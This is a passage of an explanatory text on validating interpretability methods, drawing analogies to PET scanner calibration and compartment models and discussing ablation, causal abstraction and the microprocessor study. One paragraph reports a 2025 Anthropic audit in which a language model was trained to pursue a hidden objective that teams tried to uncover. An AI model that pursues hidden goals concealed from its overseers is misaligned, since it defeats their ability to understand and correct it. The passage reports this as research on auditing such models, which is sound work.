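Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. In this network, keeping only A, only B, or both still gives the right output for 0 and 1, the only possible inputs. All three circuits therefore pass this test perfectly, and preferring the simplest doesn't decide between A and B. Testing more inputs won't help, because there are no others.

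Researchers can tell these explanations apart with a different intervention, setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0. When they set A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A. The explanation with both units matches both results. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

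Compartment models raise the same question, and for some of them mathematicians can answer it exactly. Sommariva and colleagues work through a model with two tissue pools in which trapped FDG can slowly escape at a rate k4. Perfect measurements would determine K1 and three combinations of the other constants:

- k3 + k4
- k2 + k3 + k4
- k2 × k4

Subtracting the first combination from the second gives k2. Dividing the third by k2 gives k4, and subtracting k4 from the first gives k3. Only one set of constants fits, so the model is identifiable.

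Real measurements contain noise, which makes it hard to estimate constants that have very little effect on the curve. Sommariva and colleagues report that in a model with a third tissue pool, the last two constants, k5 and k6, have so little influence that many different sets of values fit the data equally well. The usual remedy is to allow only biologically plausible values.

The ambiguity in the three-pool model comes from noise, so a better scanner would reduce it. The ambiguity between A and B exists even though the researcher can read every number exactly, and only a new kind of experiment removes it. In both cases, researchers can report what the competing explanations have in common. PET researchers, for example, often report Ki instead of the separate constants. Before the extra intervention, a researcher studying the small network can similarly report that either unit is enough.

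Interventions can also produce false positives. One family of methods, called causal abstraction, looks for a match between a network's activations and the steps of a simple algorithm. Researchers swap activations between runs and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation between activations and steps can be complicated enough, such methods can find a match even in a random network. The translation then computes the steps that the researcher attributes to the network.

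### How hospitals and researchers calibrate PET

PET researchers check the scanner, the blood measurements and the metabolic model separately, so an error in one is less likely to mask an error in another.

Technologists test the scanner with a phantom, a plastic container that holds a known amount of radioactivity. If a 6-litre cylinder contains 60 megabecquerels, the image should show 10 kilobecquerels per millilitre. If it shows 9.5, the technologist multiplies later readings by 10 ÷ 9.5, or about 1.05. Other phantoms contain small hollow spheres. The smallest, about 10 millimetres across, usually look less radioactive than they are because the scanner blurs them into their surroundings. The size of this error shows how far to trust a reading from a small tumour.

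Researchers measure arterial samples in a separate counter, whose readings have to agree with the scanner's. They can check this by taking a little liquid from the phantom and measuring it in the counter.

Repeat scans show how much a result varies when nothing has changed. If repeated measurements of the same person have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scans has a standard deviation of s × √2. A change is statistically clear at the usual 5 percent level only if it exceeds

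1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8 × s.

With a standard deviation of 5 percent, a patient's glucose rate would have to change by about 14 percent before a doctor could be reasonably sure the change was real.

None of these checks shows that the final number is really the rate of glucose use. For that, researchers need an independent measurement, such as the carbon-11 glucose scans that gave a lumped constant of 0.89. Another method works for the brain as a whole:

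glucose rate = blood flow × (glucose in arterial blood − glucose in venous blood).

If 50 millilitres of blood flow through 100 grams of brain each minute, and each millilitre loses 0.5 micromoles of glucose, the brain uses 25 micromoles per 100 grams per minute.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In a network, the interpretation needs checking more than the readings do, and the best way to check it is to try the same methods on a system that is already understood. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip found in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

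"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors are simple switches that help with some basic operation, which that game needed and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specific to Donkey Kong.

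Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. Other methods did better. One, which looks for patterns shared by many transistors, picked out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But no method revealed how the chip processes information, even though its designers could have drawn a diagram of it.

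Jonas and Kording discuss the objection that a brain isn't a microprocessor. Engineers designed the chip, it does far less in parallel, and a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. They reply that these differences don't excuse the methods' failure on the chip, since anyone who expects the methods to work on a brain should be able to say why they fail on something simpler. Critics could also object that neuroscientists start from hypotheses and design experiments to test them, whereas this study mostly applied standard analyses to a large set of recordings.

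In 2022, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag tested the removal experiment by damaging every part of a small artificial network that played an arcade game. Removing one part at a time gave a biased picture of what each part contributed, and removing parts in many combinations revealed important details that single removals missed. On this view, the Donkey Kong transistors are partly a result of crude experiments, and better ones can help. But the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of parts that nobody could test them all in a large language model.

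### Planted mechanisms and held-out interventions

AI researchers can build their own test cases. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. If an interpretability method can't find the program in such a network, it has failed on an easy case. The network with hand-set weights that exposed a missing step in cross-layer transcoders was a similar test.

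These tests share the main weakness of phantoms: they are simpler than the things they stand in for. A compiled network is much tidier than a trained one, just as a plastic cylinder doesn't breathe or move like a patient. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, reduces this problem by training transformers to follow a known circuit, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary trained networks.

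In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. This was a more realistic test, but because the successful teams could also search the training data, their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

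Researchers can't plant the mechanisms of an existing model, so they have to test their explanations with predictions. They settle on an explanation first, then predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 failed one such test, which revealed an omission that its agreement with the original run had hidden.

Running the same network twice on the same text gives the same activations, so agreement between the runs isn't evidence that an explanation of the network is stable. To test stability, researchers need to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of prompts or the autoencoder's random seed, and check whether they get the same explanation.
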